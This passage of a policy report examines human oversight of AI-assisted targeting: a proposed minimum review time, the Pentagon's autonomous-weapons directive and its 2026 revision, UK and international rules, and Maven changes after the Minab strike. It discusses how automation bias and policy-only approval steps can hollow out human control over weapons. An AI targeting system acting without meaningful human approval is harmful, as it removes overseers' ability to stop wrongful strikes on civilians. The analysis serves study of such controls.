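| Has the track jumped from another vehicle? | Probably not without replaying the video |
| Are the men inside fighters? | Rarely, unless they are visibly fighting |
| Is the intelligence behind the prompt still correct? | No, unless the screen shows its source and date |

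ARI presents five seconds as a bare minimum, but this is hard to square with its statement that operators can't properly assess and override a recommendation in ten seconds or less. ARI's account of the Tornado shootdown is also doubtful, because it says the crew had less than ten seconds, while the British inquiry found that they had about a minute. A five-second minimum wouldn't have saved the jet if a minute was too little for a crew with almost nothing to check the label against.

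The five-second minimum would change little for most Reaper strikes, which already take minutes or hours. It also would not do much to slow the approval of a large target list. At five seconds each, one person could lawfully approve all 1,000 targets from the first day of the war with Iran in 83 minutes. Commanders might even come to treat five seconds as the proper length of a check.

A mandatory wait before an attack would matter more for management by exception, where a system might otherwise attack before anybody could veto it, and perhaps for small drones. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 125 metres in five seconds, so its software would have to present the target from 125 metres farther away, when it is smaller in the picture. A law would also have to define when the wait begins. On a satellite link with a one-second delay each way, five seconds measured at the aircraft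 would leave the crew only three.

The best feature of ARI's proposal may be that a commander would need a reason to go faster than the minimum time and would have to report it, whereas at present a crew must find a reason to slow down. A longer minimum for attacks on people than for attacks on tanks would fit the evidence better, because people take longer to identify.

### The American directive and its revision

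The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last known to have been updated in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that the phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation.

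The directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A drone whose crew approve a prompt meets this definition, even if software found the target, named it and suggested the attack. The directive also requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, but it doesn't specify how closely an operator must examine a target to "select" it, so a crew could comply with the definition and still fire on a prompt.

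The term "specific group" is unclear too. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and the software has to identify which tanks in the area belonged to the formation. The commander approved an attack on the original group, but it isn't clear that his approval covers each tank the swarm now finds.

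Approval steps may also exist only in policy. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly find and attack a target while a person only supervises. In 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still had to make the final decision. If that step depends on procedure rather than hardware, commanders might be able to remove it during a war with a new order or a software setting.

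The directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy defence secretary can waive most of this for urgent military need. According to Breaking Defense, a spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Congress has since passed a law requiring the Pentagon to tell it about any waiver within 30 days, including the reason for it and how long it will last, according to a summary in the AI law database AGORA.

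On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It also told the military to adopt AI faster and reversed several of the previous administration's oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline was 3 September, but no revised directive appears to have become public by early December.

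A yearly review could help the rules keep up with the software, but it could also give officials a regular chance to weaken them. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary in June to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgment. Vendors have less power to insist on their own safeguards. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon now wants them to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

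Congress may put part of the directive into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would require human judgment, and would make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share its safety testing. Like the directive, the bill doesn't explain what human judgment would involve. The incident reports might be more useful to drone crews than the requirement for human judgment, especially if they included cases where somebody caught a wrong prompt in time.

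### Britain, the Political Declaration and the UN talks

Britain's policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (Ministry of Defence, 2022), opposes weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". It also says that the relevant people must understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers should plan for this from the start. But it accepts that a person may control a weapon by setting its limits beforehand. Its example is a ship that may have to defend itself against hypersonic missiles faster than anyone could react. The policy therefore leaves roughly as much to commanders' judgment as the American one does.

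The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), which the United States launched, asks states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits well enough to reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024. The training clause covers decision-support systems, so it applies to analysts using Maven as well as to drone crews. However, the declaration isn't legally binding, and a state could arguably satisfy the clause with a slide show about automation bias.

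A May 2025 draft under discussion at the UN's talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, goes beyond training. It would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". To detect it, a military would have to measure how its operators behave, perhaps by planting prompts or recording how long they look at what the system shows them. But the talks concern autonomous weapons, so any resulting rules might not cover a crew that approves each attack.

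In November 2026 the states in the talks had to decide what to do next. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules midway through the conference. Opposition from the United States and Russia kept the conference from agreeing to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

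### Central Command's changes after Minab

Since the Minab strike, US Central Command has worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more publicly available information and strengthened its procedures for reviewing targets before a strike.

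Checking targets against public information is the most promising change, because much of that information doesn't come from military databases. For example, a school may appear on an online map even if the military's records still list it as a base. The Decoder describes a proposal for software to compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. That would be an independent check wherever the public information was good. But a village clinic may not appear on any map, and an enemy could add a false clinic to one.

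Having Maven re-examine its own intelligence is a less independent check. If the software reads the same old record and has no recent picture, it has no evidence that could contradict that record. It may still flag a conflict between two databases that a tired analyst would miss. But when it flags nothing, analysts may treat that as proof that the target is sound, so a check meant to reduce commission errors could encourage omission errors.

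Too many flags would also be a problem. Suppose ten of 1,000 planned targets are out of date, and the software flags seven of them along with 10% of the 990 that are current. Analysts would receive 106 flags, 99 of them false. After the first few dozen, they might start dismissing flags without looking into them.

Someone must also have time to investigate, and Central Command has reportedly lost most of its civilian harm team. According to ProPublica, the Pentagon in 2025 also ended a wider programme that mapped where civilians were before attacks. Software can search more sources than those specialists could, but a specialist who calls a local aid group may learn something that isn't in any database.

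Maven also can't correct the military's official databases. If an analyst finds that a base has become a school and removes it from one target list, it may reappear on the next unless someone corrects the original record. Central Command could test the new checks on sites it knows have changed use, without telling the analysts which ones, and count the sites that only one check catches, recording which check it was.
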